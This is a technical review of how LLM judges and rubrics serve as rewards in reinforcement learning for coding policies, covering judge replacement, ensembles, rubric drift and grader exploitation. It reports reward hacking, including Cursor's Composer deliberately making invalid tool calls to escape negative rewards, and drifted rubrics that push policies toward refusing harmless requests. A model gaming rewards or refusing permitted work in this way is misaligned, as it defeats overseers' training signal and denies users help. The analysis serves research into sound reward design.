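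On HealthBench, a medical test, the untrained model scored 25.7%, and the policies trained under different judges scored between 29.6% and 33.9%. The choice of judge changed the score by up to 4.3 percentage points, more than the 3.9 points gained by training under the least successful judge. On GPQA-Diamond, a science test, the policies scored between 34.5% and 40.6%. Training under DeepSeek-V3.1 produced nearly the best score in medicine, 33.8%, but the lowest in science. A team therefore can't pick a replacement judge from a general ranking.

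The policies also learned to write answers of different lengths. On a sample of 1,000 HealthBench prompts with answers limited to about 1,024 tokens, 97% of answers from the policy trained under gpt-oss-120b reached 4,000 characters, compared with 16% for the policy trained under Gemini and 4% for the untrained model. If a team replaced a judge that rewards long answers, the policy would probably keep writing them until training under the new judge made them shorter. Liu and colleagues kept the same judge or judges throughout each run, so they did not observe this.

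The medical result needs some caution because GPT-4o-mini was both the best training judge and the HealthBench evaluator, although the ranking stayed similar when a model from another family regraded the answers. The reported uncertainty in medicine comes from resampling the test questions, so it doesn't measure how much the scores would vary if the team repeated the training. In science, the team trained each policy with five random seeds.

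### Why averaging two judges did not help

A team that distrusts a single judge might average the scores of two. When Liu and colleagues trained a policy on the average of DeepSeek's and Gemini's scores, it scored 30.7% on HealthBench, between the 33.8% and 29.6% reached using the two judges separately. In science, the policy trained on the average scored 36.3%, slightly above the results with either judge alone but well below the best single-judge result, which came from a third judge.

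Averaging helps most when the judges are about equally good and their errors are independent. Averaging two judges only halves the weaker judge's consistent errors. Suppose the better judge scores two answers 5 and 3, and the weaker judge scores them 1 and 4. The averages are 3 and 3.5, so the weaker judge has reversed the order. Averaging also hides disagreement, since scores of 5 and 1 give the same average as two scores of 3.

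Shared errors limit how much extra votes can improve accuracy. Yang and colleagues found that five votes from their smallest judge raised its accuracy on LLMBar only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

The ensemble that Liu and colleagues propose gives confident judges more weight and ignores rollouts on which the judges disagree strongly. Each judge rates an answer from 1 to 5. The software reads the probability that the judge assigned to each of the five ratings, and calculates the expected rating and its variance. A judge's weight is

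weight = 1 / (1 + variance)

and the reward is

reward = (sum of weight × expected rating) / (5 × sum of weights)

If one judge puts all its probability on a 4, its expected rating is 4, its variance is 0 and its weight is 1. If the other splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5, its expected rating is 3, its variance is 4 and its weight is 0.2. The reward is 0.77, compared with 0.70 for a plain average.

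The software then compares the ratings. In medicine, if they differ by more than 1.2 points (30% of the scale), it replaces the rollout's reward with the mean reward of the rollouts it has kept. This makes the rollout's advantage zero, so the rollout doesn't affect the update. The ratings in the example differ by 1 point, so the software would keep that rollout.

| Reward | DeepSeek and Gemini, HealthBench | DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, HealthBench |
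|---|---|---|
| Better judge alone | 33.8% | 33.9% |
| Plain average | 30.7% | not reported |
| Plain average, dropping disagreements | 34.7% | 29.5% |
| Weighted by confidence | not tested | 33.0% |
| Weighted by confidence, dropping disagreements | not tested | 36.4% |

The full method scored highest. Liu and colleagues conclude that dropping disagreements contributes the most, but their results are less consistent than that suggests. With plain averaging, the DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini pair scored below either judge alone, even after dropping disagreements. Small changes in the cut-off also had erratic effects. With the other pair, on the sample of 1,000 prompts, the policy scored 31.4% with all rollouts kept, 27.3% with 2% dropped and 33.0% with 5% dropped. Variation between training runs may explain part of this. The team also chose the cut-off for medicine using questions from HealthBench,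 which probably inflated the 36.4% score. For science, they chose it using separate questions, and the ensemble's lead over the best single judge (41.2% to 40.6%) was not statistically significant.

Dropping rollouts on which the judges disagree can also let harmful edits go unpenalised in code review. If one judge notices that an edit breaks a distant module and the other misses it, the software ignores the rollout.

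### When the policy outgrows the judge

Keeping one judge for the whole run avoids these inconsistencies, but the judge may become less accurate as the policy improves. Singh, Xu and colleagues tested this in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (2025), using judges trained on competition mathematics. They split the models that produced the answers into a weaker group, which solved about 25% of the problems, and a stronger group, which solved about 45%. Within each group, they paired right and wrong answers to the same problem and trained judges to pick the right one.

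The experiments used three base models and three training methods. In all nine combinations, a judge trained on the weaker models' answers was less accurate on the stronger models' answers. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers did better on them in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points, so at least part of the drop came from outdated training data. Some of it could also be because stronger models make subtler mathematical mistakes. The judges trained on the stronger models' answers lost little accuracy on the weaker models' answers and sometimes gained some. For two of the three base models, further training an existing judge on the stronger models' answers worked almost as well as training a new one.

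The effect may be smaller in reinforcement learning than in this experiment, because the policy changes gradually and all the answers come from the same model. Prompted judges, which lack this specialised training, may also become outdated at a different rate.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) argues for retraining the judge along with the policy. In its three-model system, a challenger writes tasks, a solver answers them and a judge scores the answers. The judge is a reward model with no written rubric. Each iteration trains the challenger for 5 steps, then the solver for 15, then the judge for 8. The judge stays fixed while the other two learn, so it doesn't change in the middle of a group.

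If the judge learned from its own scores, it could reinforce its own mistakes. The team instead used pairs of answers whose order it could predict from how the models had produced them. In one kind of pair, the solver's answer should beat an answer by the challenger, which had no training in solving tasks. In the other, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks should beat the solver's direct answer. For each pair, the judge is trained to minimise

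loss = −log σ(score of the better answer − score of the worse answer)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so nothing in it keeps the judge's overall level constant from one iteration to the next. GRPO tolerates that, but a critic or a fixed threshold would not.

With Qwen3-4B-Base as the challenger and solver, a version with a fixed judge kept pace with the full system for three iterations and then levelled off. The full system, which updates its judge, kept improving through all ten. It finished 1.66 points ahead on mathematics, reasoning and instruction following, and 4.44 points ahead on open-ended writing and chat. This is the most direct evidence that updating a judge can help, but the benchmarks did not include programming.

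The predicted orderings were often wrong at first. When Chu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the answers, it preferred the assembled answer in only 21% of pairs at the first iteration. The figure passed 50% at the fourth iteration and later reached 70 to 80%. A team that retrained a code judge this way would be wise to check its labels before each update. Chu and colleagues have not tried the approach in this system on rubric judges that write out their verdicts, and they leave that to future work.

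### Rechecking a judge after an update

Lee and colleagues propose a four-stage routine for judges that change between or during projects. Before training, a team fixes the question the judge answers and the confidence at which the team will trust a verdict. It then tests the judge on human-labelled responses, trains a policy with the judge while measuring how much harm the judge misses, and has people review a sample of late rollouts. When the provider updates the judge, the team repeats the offline test, confirms that the confidence threshold still works, and repeats the measurements on runs that use the new version. When the team adopts a different judge, it repeats all four stages.

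Rescoring 4,324 responses with a new version of Jev cost $0.14. The two versions agreed on 98.2 to 99.3% of the items in each dataset. On one set of 267 harmful responses, the old version confidently passed 30 as safe and the new one 29. High agreement with the old judge shows that the replacement will behave similarly, including where both are wrong.

The threshold did not need to change for the new judge version. The original selection rule would have lowered it from 0.93 to 0.86, but only because of one or two of the 100 calibration items. The team kept the old value as long as it met the accuracy requirement, because recalibrating after every update would have changed the grader in response to noise.

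Offline tests can't show how a policy will respond to a new judge. Lee and colleagues trained Llama with WildGuard, an open safety classifier, instead of Jev, and used two other models to measure the results. One model's measurements showed that confidently missed harm rose from 0.95% to 2.01% of responses to harmful prompts in one of two runs. The other model's measurements showed no increase, and no human reviewed those responses. The study used the two versions of Jev in separate runs with different policies, so it did not test an update during training.

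### Making the switch

Zhang and Yang have the old and new judges score the same material before a team relies on the new one, as do Lee and colleagues. For a coding run, that material should include complete groups of recent rollouts, since the new judge will grade similar patches. Each judge should score some of the material twice, so that the team can distinguish a difference between the judges from each judge's ordinary inconsistency.

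Comparing only the averages would miss the most damaging changes. One measure of agreement in ranking is Kendall's tau, which in the absence of ties is

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Four patches form six pairs. The judge that reversed the top two date-parser patches agrees with the old judge on the order of five pairs and disagrees on one, so Kendall's tau is 0.67, even though the two judges' average scores are identical.

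Zhang and Yang suggest a test of about 200 judge calls on items of known quality:

- If more than half of the scores have the same value, or the judge barely separates good items from flawed ones, don't use it.
- If the two judges agree on the ranking less than each agrees with itself, keep the old judge or rescore everything with the new one.
- If the ranking holds but more than 10% of items cross a decision threshold, adjust the new scores to the old scale.

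They chose these limits by convention and formalised them after seeing much of their data. The test then gave plausible diagnoses for two other pairs of models, but it has not been tried on a training run. With GRPO, the adjustment in the last case is unnecessary unless the grader uses thresholds or combines the score with another reward.

The remaining steps are inferences from how the algorithms compute advantages, not published practice. A team can calculate the advantages of recent rollouts under both judges and count how many change sign, which shows how much of the training would be reversed. If many do, the team needs statistical tests on human-labelled anchors to establish which judge is right, because the comparison alone can't.

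The switch should happen at a group boundary. The old judge finishes every group it has begun, the new judge scores only new groups, and the software stores the judge version with each score. If the algorithm uses a critic, the team can first retrain it on old rollouts that the new judge has rescored. Saving a checkpoint at the switch lets the team go back if needed. As a controlled test, the team can also train one copy of the policy from that checkpoint with each judge for a few steps, then compare the two copies on tests that neither judge influences.

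When the judge is replaced, the reward curve needs a visible break, because the scores before and after the switch come from different judges. Suppose the average reward falls from 0.70 to 0.62 at the switch. If the old judge scores a sample of the new rollouts at 0.71, the drop probably comes from a stricter judge rather than a worse policy. Scoring such samples with both judges for several steps after the switch would distinguish changes in the policy from changes in the scale.

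## What happens when the rubric is revised during a run?

Revising a rubric can reverse which of two patches training favours, even if the policy, the judge and the patches stay the same. Suppose a judge marks two passing patches from 1 to 5 on GAGAR's criteria of approach, implementation, minimality, side effects and consistency. Patch A gets 5, 5, 2, 4 and 4, because it fixes the root cause thoroughly but also tidies code outside the task. Patch B gets 4, 4, 5, 4 and 4. With GAGAR's weights, the totals are

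A = 0.30 × 5 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.10 × 4 = 4.15

B = 0.30 × 4 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.10 × 4 = 4.20

The team then decides that the policy has become too timid, and moves 0.10 of the weight from minimality to approach:

A = 0.40 × 5 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.10 × 4 = 4.45

B = 0.40 × 4 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.10 × 5 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.10 × 4 = 4.10

If these totals were the rewards of a group of two, GRPO would give A an advantage of −1 before the revision and +1 after it. A much smaller edit would have the same effect. Each 0.01 of weight moved changes the gap between the patches by 0.04, so moving slightly more than 0.0125 puts A ahead.

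The average reward rises from 4.175 to 4.275 at the same moment, although the policy has produced nothing new.

The example uses the weighted total as the reward. GAGAR would keep B ahead under both sets of weights, because its top tier requires at least 4 on every criterion and A scores 2 on minimality. Such rules limit the effect of changing the weights, but a team can revise the rules too. If a team lowered the top tier's minimum to 2, both patches would qualify and the new weights would put A first.

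### Revised rubrics that pass their checks

A careful team would test a revised rubric before using it, usually by measuring how often the judge then agrees with human labels on a benchmark. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, showed that this check can miss large changes. In their experiments, a judge read two chat answers and picked the better one. The team changed only the wording of the rubric, then compared the judge's choices with human preferences on the benchmark used to approve the rubric and on different material, called the target. A revision causes what they call rubric-induced preference drift if it meets two conditions:

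benchmark agreement after ≥ benchmark agreement before − ε

target agreement after < target agreement before − τ

Here ε is a small tolerance and τ is the smallest loss that counts as drift.

Ding and colleagues searched automatically for wordings that met both conditions, so their results show how far a rubric can drift without failing its check. A typical revision would probably drift less. The table gives the accuracy of their main judge, Qwen3-14B, before and after the revision, with one row for each pairing of benchmark and target data.

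| Data | Quality judged | Benchmark accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-Real | Helpfulness | 72.8% → 73.2% | 61.9% → 52.4% |
| Ultra-Creative | Helpfulness | 72.8% → 72.1% | 59.1% → 54.5% |
| SafeRLHF-RMB | Harmlessness | 68.6% → 70.6% | 82.6% → 54.7% |
| Anthropic-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | 67.4% → 69.1% | 69.8% → 62.7% |

In the worst case, target accuracy fell by 27.9 percentage points, to little better than guessing, while benchmark accuracy rose by 2 points. A team that checked only the benchmark would have adopted that rubric as an improvement.

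Two of the study's comparison methods are closer to what a well-meaning team might do. One improved the rubric for the benchmark alone, and its effect on the target ranged from a gain of 2.4 points to a loss of 4.7. The other generated new rubrics without feedback on their performance. With Qwen3-14B, these rubrics scored slightly higher than the original on all four benchmarks but 2.1 to 4.7 points lower on all four targets. Ordinary rewording can evidently cause some accidental drift, though much less than a deliberate search for drift does.

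Reading the new rubric would probably not reveal the problem. In blind comparisons, people and two language models tended to prefer the revised rubrics to the originals. Changing the judge doesn't solve it either. The rubric behind the 27.9-point loss also caused losses of 21.7 points for Gemma-3-27B and 18.8 points for DeepSeek-V3, although the team had optimised it only for Qwen3-14B.

The shift also affected trained policies. Ding and colleagues had the judge label pairs of answers under each rubric, then trained policies on the labels with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from preferred and rejected answers without calculating rewards or advantages. DeepSeek-V3 then compared answers from two Llama-3-8B policies, one trained under the revised rubric and one under the original. When both training and testing used target material, the policy trained under the revised rubric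 won 40.2% of comparisons on Ultra-Real and 41.7% on Anthropic-SafeRLHF. A 50% win rate would mean no difference.

It also lost when training and testing used only benchmark material, with win rates of 43.1% and 33.7%, even though the judge's accuracy on the benchmark had not fallen. This can happen because two equally accurate rubrics can be wrong about different pairs. In the team's examples, policies trained under revised rubrics gave one-word answers where a short explanation would have helped, or refused harmless requests.

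Ding and colleagues tried three common safeguards. They showed the judge a few correctly labelled examples, took the majority vote of three judges, or required the revised rubric to hold up on a second benchmark. The table gives the loss in target accuracy that remained, in percentage points:

| Safeguard | Ultra-Real | Ultra-Creative | SafeRLHF-RMB | Anthropic-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 4.6 | 27.9 | 7.1 |
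| Labelled examples | 9.0 | 5.1 | 25.3 | 7.1 |
| Majority of three judges | 5.8 | 4.1 | 25.7 | 7.0 |
| Second benchmark | 4.3 | 2.5 | 27.9 | 4.8 |

The second benchmark helped most in three cases but did not help in the worst one. Adding test material helps only if it exposes the change, and here a rubric could pass two safety benchmarks and still fail on a third set of safety questions.

None of this material was code, and the team compared separate policies instead of revising a rubric partway through a run. In coding, tests would limit the damage. If the reward multiplies the rubric score by the test result, as some of Xiaomi's rewards do, no revision can make a failing patch beat a passing one. A revision can still reorder the patches that pass, and this is most likely to go unnoticed on kinds of task that the check leaves out. For example, a rubric approved on small Python bug fixes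 might misjudge large changes to a Rust library.

### Intended and unintended drift

A team that revises a rubric chooses the new wording but may not foresee all of its effects. Shan and Shao distinguish intentional from unintentional drift. Their example of intentional drift is EvoLM, which is designed to rewrite its rubrics as the policy learns. Its criteria began as general instructions, such as to ensure mathematical accuracy, and became checkable facts, such as that the largest possible area in one problem is 144.

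The distinction applies better to the effects of an edit than to the edit itself. In the opening example, the team intended to reward better approaches, but it may not have intended to favour a patch that scores 2 for minimality.

Shan and Shao take their example of unintentional drift from Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges answers against written principles. In their account, "harmlessness" at first meant avoiding harm, but under heavy optimisation it came to mean refusing every sensitive request. They attribute the drift to a change in how the policy interpreted the wording, which stayed the same.

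This second example is probably not rubric drift, because the grader applies the rubric, not the policy. If the grader would still have given the early answers their original scores, only the policy had changed, and this was reward hacking. A team can fix a drifted grader by restoring the earlier version, but that doesn't help if the policy has exploited a fault that was there from the start. In that case, the team has to correct the fault.

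A change in the judge causes drift even when the rubric's text stays the same. Shan and Shao list it as one of three causes, along with changes in the policy's responses and attempts to game the criteria. Of the three, only a change in the judge would alter the score of a saved response.

The measure they propose supports this reading. For each criterion, the judge scores a fixed set of responses at the start of training and again at step *t*, and

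drift = 1 − correlation between the scores at step *t* and the scores at the start

If the grader is unchanged and perfectly repeatable, the correlation is 1 and the drift is 0, no matter how much the policy has changed. By this measure, the Constitutional AI example would show no drift unless the grader had also changed.

Shan and Shao have not tested the measure, and it would need some adjustments. With an inconsistent judge, two scorings at the start might correlate at only 0.9, which would register as drift of 0.1 before training had begun, so a team would need to measure that baseline first. The measure also misses changes in weights, because it is calculated separately for each criterion. In the opening example, the preferred patch changes but every criterion score stays the same, so the measured drift is 0 throughout. Applying the same formula to the combined reward as well would help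 to catch such cases.

### The case for revising

A fixed rubric can penalise only the failures its authors anticipated. Suppose a coding rubric gives credit for adding a test. Early in training, this separates careful patches from careless ones. Later, every patch includes a test, but some of the tests check only that the function runs, so the criterion no longer separates the two. The team can then make the criterion stricter, for instance by requiring that the test fail on the original code.

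Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how often a fixed rubric still gave useful guidance. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO for 500 steps on medicine, science, writing, role-play and instruction following. Claude Sonnet 5, which did not see the rubrics, compared pairs of responses within each group. At the end of training, the rubric's ordering matched Sonnet's in only 38.4% of pairs and failed to match it in 34.0%. In the remaining 27.6%, the rubric gave both responses the same reward. That reward was low in 12.0% of all pairs, often because the policy could not meet the criteria, and high in 15.6%.

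Some systems try to repair such faults while training continues. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) revises the whole grader as well as the criteria. Every five training steps, a language model reviews recent responses and the scores that each part of the grader gave them, looks for the main fault, and proposes several limited changes. Each change can alter a criterion, how it is scored, or how scores are combined. EvoRS then rescores the same saved responses with the current grader and each candidate version. It adopts the candidate that best corrects the faulty scores without disturbing the sound ones or removing useful differences within groups. If no candidate is better, it keeps the current grader.

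Changing the rubric's text may not be enough if the way scores are combined stays the same. Suppose a patch scores 5 on each of five equally weighted criteria, and the team adds a sixth for a serious new fault, on which the patch scores 1. Its average is still 4.33. A rule that instead subtracts 3 points for the fault would lower the score from 5 to 2.

Li and colleagues tested EvoRS on writing and role-play, not code, with Qwen3-4B as the policy. Their main baselines used either one fixed rubric for all tasks or a fixed rubric for each task. They also tested the method from DR Tulu, a 2025 system for producing research reports, which adds criteria to each task's rubric based on the policy's current responses. Three language models scored the results on WritingBench and on CoSER, a role-play benchmark:

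| Reward used in training | WritingBench | CoSER |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| One fixed rubric for all tasks | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| A fixed rubric for each task | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| DR Tulu's added criteria | 56.2 | 59.6 |
| EvoRS, revising only the criteria | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| EvoRS, final grader used from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| EvoRS, full method | 57.0 | 65.7 |

The gain over fixed rubrics is large in role-play and small in writing. Serious failures of the kind that a rubric may overlook occurred in 10.0% of role-play responses under EvoRS, compared with 16.0% and 22.0% under the two fixed rubrics. With the larger Qwen3-8B as the policy, fixed rubrics for each task lowered the CoSER score from 64.5 to 62.0, while EvoRS raised it to 66.4.

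The second-to-last row gives the most direct evidence on whether a better rubric at the outset would have been enough. Li and colleagues took the final grader from an EvoRS run and used it to train a new policy from the beginning. That policy did little better than those trained with the original fixed rubrics, so the benefit seems to depend on changing the grader as the policy learns. But EvoRS had fitted its final grader to an experienced policy, and that grader may have been poorly suited to a new one. The result therefore doesn't rule out that a fixed grader designed for the whole run would be enough.

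DR Tulu's added criteria did no better than fixed rubrics in this test. This is weak evidence against them, because the method was designed for research reports and the comparison comes from a team with a competing method. But it does show that revising a rubric does not automatically help.

Wang and colleagues list several methods that rewrite criteria in response to the policy's outputs. One, DynamicRubric (2026), updates the evaluator along with the policy. Their experiments include two others. EvoRubric removes and regenerates criteria, and AMARIS revises them using a memory of earlier changes. The table gives Qwen3.5-4B's average scores across the five domains, including those for Wang and colleagues' own system, HarnessRL, which can change the choice of tasks, the policy's hints and the rubric.

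| Training method | New tasks, scored with the original rubrics | Outside benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 57.8 | 43.9 |
| EvoRubric | 60.7 | 46.2 |
| AMARIS | 60.9 | 46.5 |
| HarnessRL, changing only the rubric | 61.2 | 47.2 |
| HarnessRL, full method | 64.5 | 49.8 |

In the first column, policies trained on revised rubrics scored about 3 points higher than the policy trained on the original rubrics throughout, even though scoring with the original rubrics should favour the latter. Four of the five outside benchmarks did not use the training judge, so the gains on those four are unlikely to reflect only a bias shared by the policy and that judge.

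Revision also had drawbacks. AMARIS reduced the share of pairs in which both responses got the same high reward, but raised the share with the same low reward from 12.0% to 13.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stricter criteria had become too hard for the policy to meet. Full HarnessRL reduced both kinds of tie, but its rewards still ranked the responses in the same order as Sonnet in only 48.9% of pairs.

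None of these experiments trained a policy to write code. The closest case is Cursor adding new rewards while training Composer 2, but that was a practical decision, not a controlled test. Revision may also bring smaller gains in coding, where tests already separate many good patches from bad ones. Wang and colleagues found that HarnessRL's lead over the best competing method was smallest on new instruction-following tasks, at 0.9 points, compared with 3.7 in writing and role-play. They attribute the smaller lead to instruction-following criteria being almost checkable by rule.

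### The case for freezing

Rewards from before and after a rubric revision are not comparable, as with a change of judge. Wang and colleagues follow one training task, a question about cellulose filter paper, through a HarnessRL run. Between steps 130 and 260, the average reward fell from 100.0 to 32.8, while a separate measure of quality based on Sonnet's comparisons rose from 58.1 to 61.0. The reward fell because the rubric had become stricter, so the reward curve was a misleading measure of the policy's progress.

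Revising the rubric during a run can also waste training. If the team rewards small patches for 100 steps and thorough rewrites for the next 100, the policy may spend the second period unlearning what it learned in the first.

Feng, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Engine* that a reward should stay fixed while an agent is working to improve against it. Their system handles office work and other tasks that require tools. For each task, it writes pass-or-fail requirements and graded quality criteria, and attaches a repeatable check to each one. A check may be a program or a model's judgment, and every verdict comes with its supporting evidence. If a weekly report claims a 92% completion rate, for example, a check can recalculate the rate from the source rows, find that it is 78% and record both figures.

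Before using these checks, the system tries to find cases that they get wrong. It creates examples that should pass, examples that break a particular requirement and near misses. Separate language models label them without seeing the checks or the reason for each example. When a check disagrees with a label, the system proposes a repair, which must meet three conditions:

- Every case that the old version judged correctly is still correct.
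- At least one of the newly found errors is now correct.
- No case is left without a verdict.

For the date parser, the focused patch could be an example that should pass the criterion "Stays within the task", and the sprawling patch one that should fail. A near miss could be a patch that edits a second module because the fix requires it. Suppose the sprawling patch wrongly passes under the current wording. Replacing that wording with "Changes only one file" would correct the error but fail the near miss, which correctly passes now. This change would fail the first condition, even if it also corrected ten other cases.

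After the repairs, the system freezes the checks for a whole round of work. If it finds faults during the round, it can use them only when it builds the next version. Any improvement within a round must come from better work, because the checks stay the same.

Feng and colleagues note that the labels come from language models, so the rule protects a wrong label as firmly as a right one. They also note that the rule covers only the cases collected so far, and that a revision between rounds doesn't have to satisfy it.

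In their experiments, the frozen checks avoided reversing the official grader's order in 82.3% of pairs on one benchmark and 80.5% on another. The share of tasks on which the agent succeeded in all three attempts rose from 45.0% to 54.0% on the first benchmark and from 78.4% to 83.7% on the second. But the method uses many more model calls than a single attempt, and the team reports no comparison with equal computing budgets. The method also never updates the agent's weights, so the results show that a tested, frozen reward can help an agent revise its work and choose among versions of it, but not that freezing improves reinforcement learning, for code or anything else.

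The two camps disagree mainly about how long a grader version should last. EvoRS keeps its grader fixed for five training steps at a time, and Reward Engine allows changes between rounds. Both compare old and new versions on saved work before switching. A longer interval makes the rewards easier to compare but gives the policy more time to learn from a fault. At Xiaomi's rate of about 25,000 rollouts per step, a fault could affect roughly 125,000 rollouts between revisions made every five steps.

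### What a rubric update has to prove

A higher reward doesn't show that a new rubric is better, because a more lenient rubric can also raise the reward. HarnessRL therefore rejects a rise in reward as evidence for a rubric update, a principle Wang and colleagues take from an earlier system called DecoEvo.

When HarnessRL suspects that a criterion rewards a superficial feature, it requires the replacement to lower the reward. A model proposes the change, and the judge regrades the same saved group of eight responses. The test calculates

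change = average reward under the old rubric − average reward under the new rubric

A rubric revision must change scores by 3.1 to 28.0 points on a 100-point scale. To account for judge nondeterminism, Wang and colleagues regraded groups with an unchanged rubric and set the lower limit so that only 5% of the resulting changes exceeded it. The upper limit blocks drastic revisions. Each new or rewritten criterion must also produce different verdicts within the group, so that it affects the advantages.

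Grading the same responses with both rubrics separates the rubric's effect from the policy's, but it doesn't show that the right responses lost points. In the following invented group, the old rubric gives all four patches 0.9. Two are large because the task requires it, and two contain needless edits.

| Patch | Old rubric | Useful revision | Harmful revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, all of it necessary | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
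| Large, all of it necessary | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Padded with needless edits | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Padded with needless edits | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Both revisions lower the average by 20 points on a 100-point scale and separate the patches, so both could pass HarnessRL's test. Only labels that don't depend on either rubric can distinguish the two revisions. HarnessRL relies on a model to diagnose the fault correctly before proposing a change. Three annotators reviewed 200 accepted rubric updates and judged that 82.5% addressed the fault the model had diagnosed.

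A sound test for a coding run would therefore combine several of these methods. The team should score the same saved rollouts under both rubrics and allow for the judge's usual variation, as when comparing two judges. It should also check against independent labels that the new scores are more accurate. The rollouts should include recent ones that show the fault, older ones that the old rubric handled well, and examples of every main type of task in the run. Covering every main type matters because Ding and colleagues' revised rubrics passed when tested on one kind of material and failed on another.

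An inconsistent judge can make a harmless revision break Reward Engine's rule against losing any correct case. Suppose the old rubric gets 40 cases right, and each has a 2% chance of a wrong verdict on another reading. A revision that changed nothing would lose at least one case about 55% of the time. Taking the majority of three readings would reduce that to about 5%. Reward Engine limits the problem by storing its verdicts and rerunning only the checks that a repair affects.

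Some evidence suggests that testing rubric updates helps, though again not in code. When Li and colleagues removed EvoRS's option to reject every proposed change, its CoSER score fell from 65.7 to 63.9. In HarnessRL, testing also made criteria less likely to change back and forth, which pushes the policy in one direction and then the other. In the last 100 steps, 1.6% of accepted rubric updates undid a recent change to the same criterion, compared with 14.1% when Wang and colleagues removed the test.

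Removing the test also lowered HarnessRL's average on new tasks from 64.5 to 59.5, but the test screens changes to tasks and hints as well as to rubrics. Replacing only HarnessRL's rubric updates with EvoRubric's untested ones lowered the score to 63.3, so checking rubric updates probably adds closer to 1 point than 5.

The checks made each step slower. HarnessRL took 6.7 hours per 100 steps on its cluster, compared with 4.3 for training with a fixed rubric, and its acceptance tests accounted for half of the difference. It still reached its best score on the outside benchmarks sooner than fixed-rubric training did, in 17.5 hours compared with 20.4, because it needed 250 steps instead of 475.

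Wang and colleagues also protect certain original criteria. HarnessRL can't rewrite them, and it holds their combined share of the weight constant. It can still move weight from one protected criterion to another, so it could propose the revision in the opening example even if approach and minimality were both protected. To catch that change, a team would need a saved pair of patches like A and B, labeled to show which should win.

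## Do policies exploit an inconsistent grader?

Policies readily learn to exploit a judge's persistent errors, but there is little evidence that they exploit its inconsistency. In controlled studies outside coding, policies found features that a judge wrongly rewarded and produced them increasingly often. Purely random errors give a policy nothing similar to find, unless the grader's rules make a variable score worth more than a steady one.

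### Lasting faults, temporary faults and chance

If a judge always accepts unrelated edits that come with a confident comment, it has a stable bias, and training can reinforce these comments throughout the run.

Suppose that only one version of the judge makes this mistake, and that it grades rollouts from step 100 to step 200. The policy can get higher scores from the mistake only if it produces such comments during those steps. It may keep producing them afterwards, until the next version's lower scores train it to stop.

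If a judge accepts unrelated edits at random, the comments don't make acceptance more likely. To exploit the randomness itself, a policy would have to benefit from it, for instance by writing patches whose scores vary widely each time the judge reads them.

None of this requires the policy to understand the grader, because training reinforces whatever preceded a high reward.

### When an unpredictable score pays

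If the judge's errors average zero, a patch with a true score of 0.45 earns 0.45 on average, whether its scores have a standard deviation of 0.02 or 0.10. Making the judge's scores noisier therefore doesn't raise the policy's average score.

A pass mark changes this. Suppose the grader pays 1 for a score of at least 0.50 and 0 for anything lower. If the errors follow a normal distribution,

chance of passing = Φ((true score − pass mark) / noise)

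where Φ has the same meaning as in the earlier noise formula.

| True score | Noise of 0.02 | Noise of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.6% | 31% |
| 0.55 | 99.4% | 69% |

Noisy grading raises the expected reward of a patch whose true score is below the pass mark and lowers it for a patch above the mark, so the policy has an incentive to be unpredictable only on tasks it does poorly. For example, if every patch in a GRPO group has a true score of 0.45, but half get steady scores and half get noisy ones, the noisy patches have an average advantage of +0.15 and the steady ones −0.15, before advantages are divided by the standard deviation.

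A policy can exploit an inconsistent judge only if it has some influence over how consistently the judge scores its work. It plausibly does, because judges of code contradict themselves more often on hard comparisons than on easy ones. For example, a long patch that mixes necessary and needless edits might get more variable scores than a short one.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can have the same effect without a pass mark. In a group of two, the division always turns the advantages into +1 and −1. Suppose one patch always scores 0.50 and the other has a true score of 0.45. With noise of 0.02, the weaker patch almost always loses, and its advantage averages −0.99. With noise of 0.10, it wins 31% of the time and its advantage averages −0.38. Without the division, its advantage averages −0.025 at both noise levels.

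Retries can magnify the incentive. A team might regrade failed patches in case the judge made a mistake, or let the policy resubmit a patch after changing a comment. If any pass counts, the patch with a true score of 0.45 benefits greatly from noise:

| Grading rule | Noise of 0.02 | Noise of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 0.6% pass | 31% pass |
| Any pass in three readings | 1.9% | 67% |
| Majority of three readings | under 0.1% | 23% |
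| Average of three scores | under 0.1% | 19% |

Rules that discard failed gradings create a similar incentive. If the software drops every rollout for which the judge returns no readable verdict, a poor rollout that confuses the judge receives no negative advantage. An ensemble that ignores rollouts on which two judges disagree has the same weakness. GAGAR's fallback to test results has it to a lesser degree, because a sloppy patch that passes the tests can avoid a low rank.

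### How Composer avoided negative rewards

A coding policy has exploited a discard rule in practice. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its Composer model on real users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. The training software originally discarded examples that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward.

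An example with invented rewards shows why this raised the average reward. If success earned 1 and failure −1, an honest attempt with a 20% chance of success would average −0.6, while a broken call would earn 0. Breaking the call would be the better choice whenever the chance of success was below 50%. Cursor fixed the fault by counting broken calls as negative examples.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalize it for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function.

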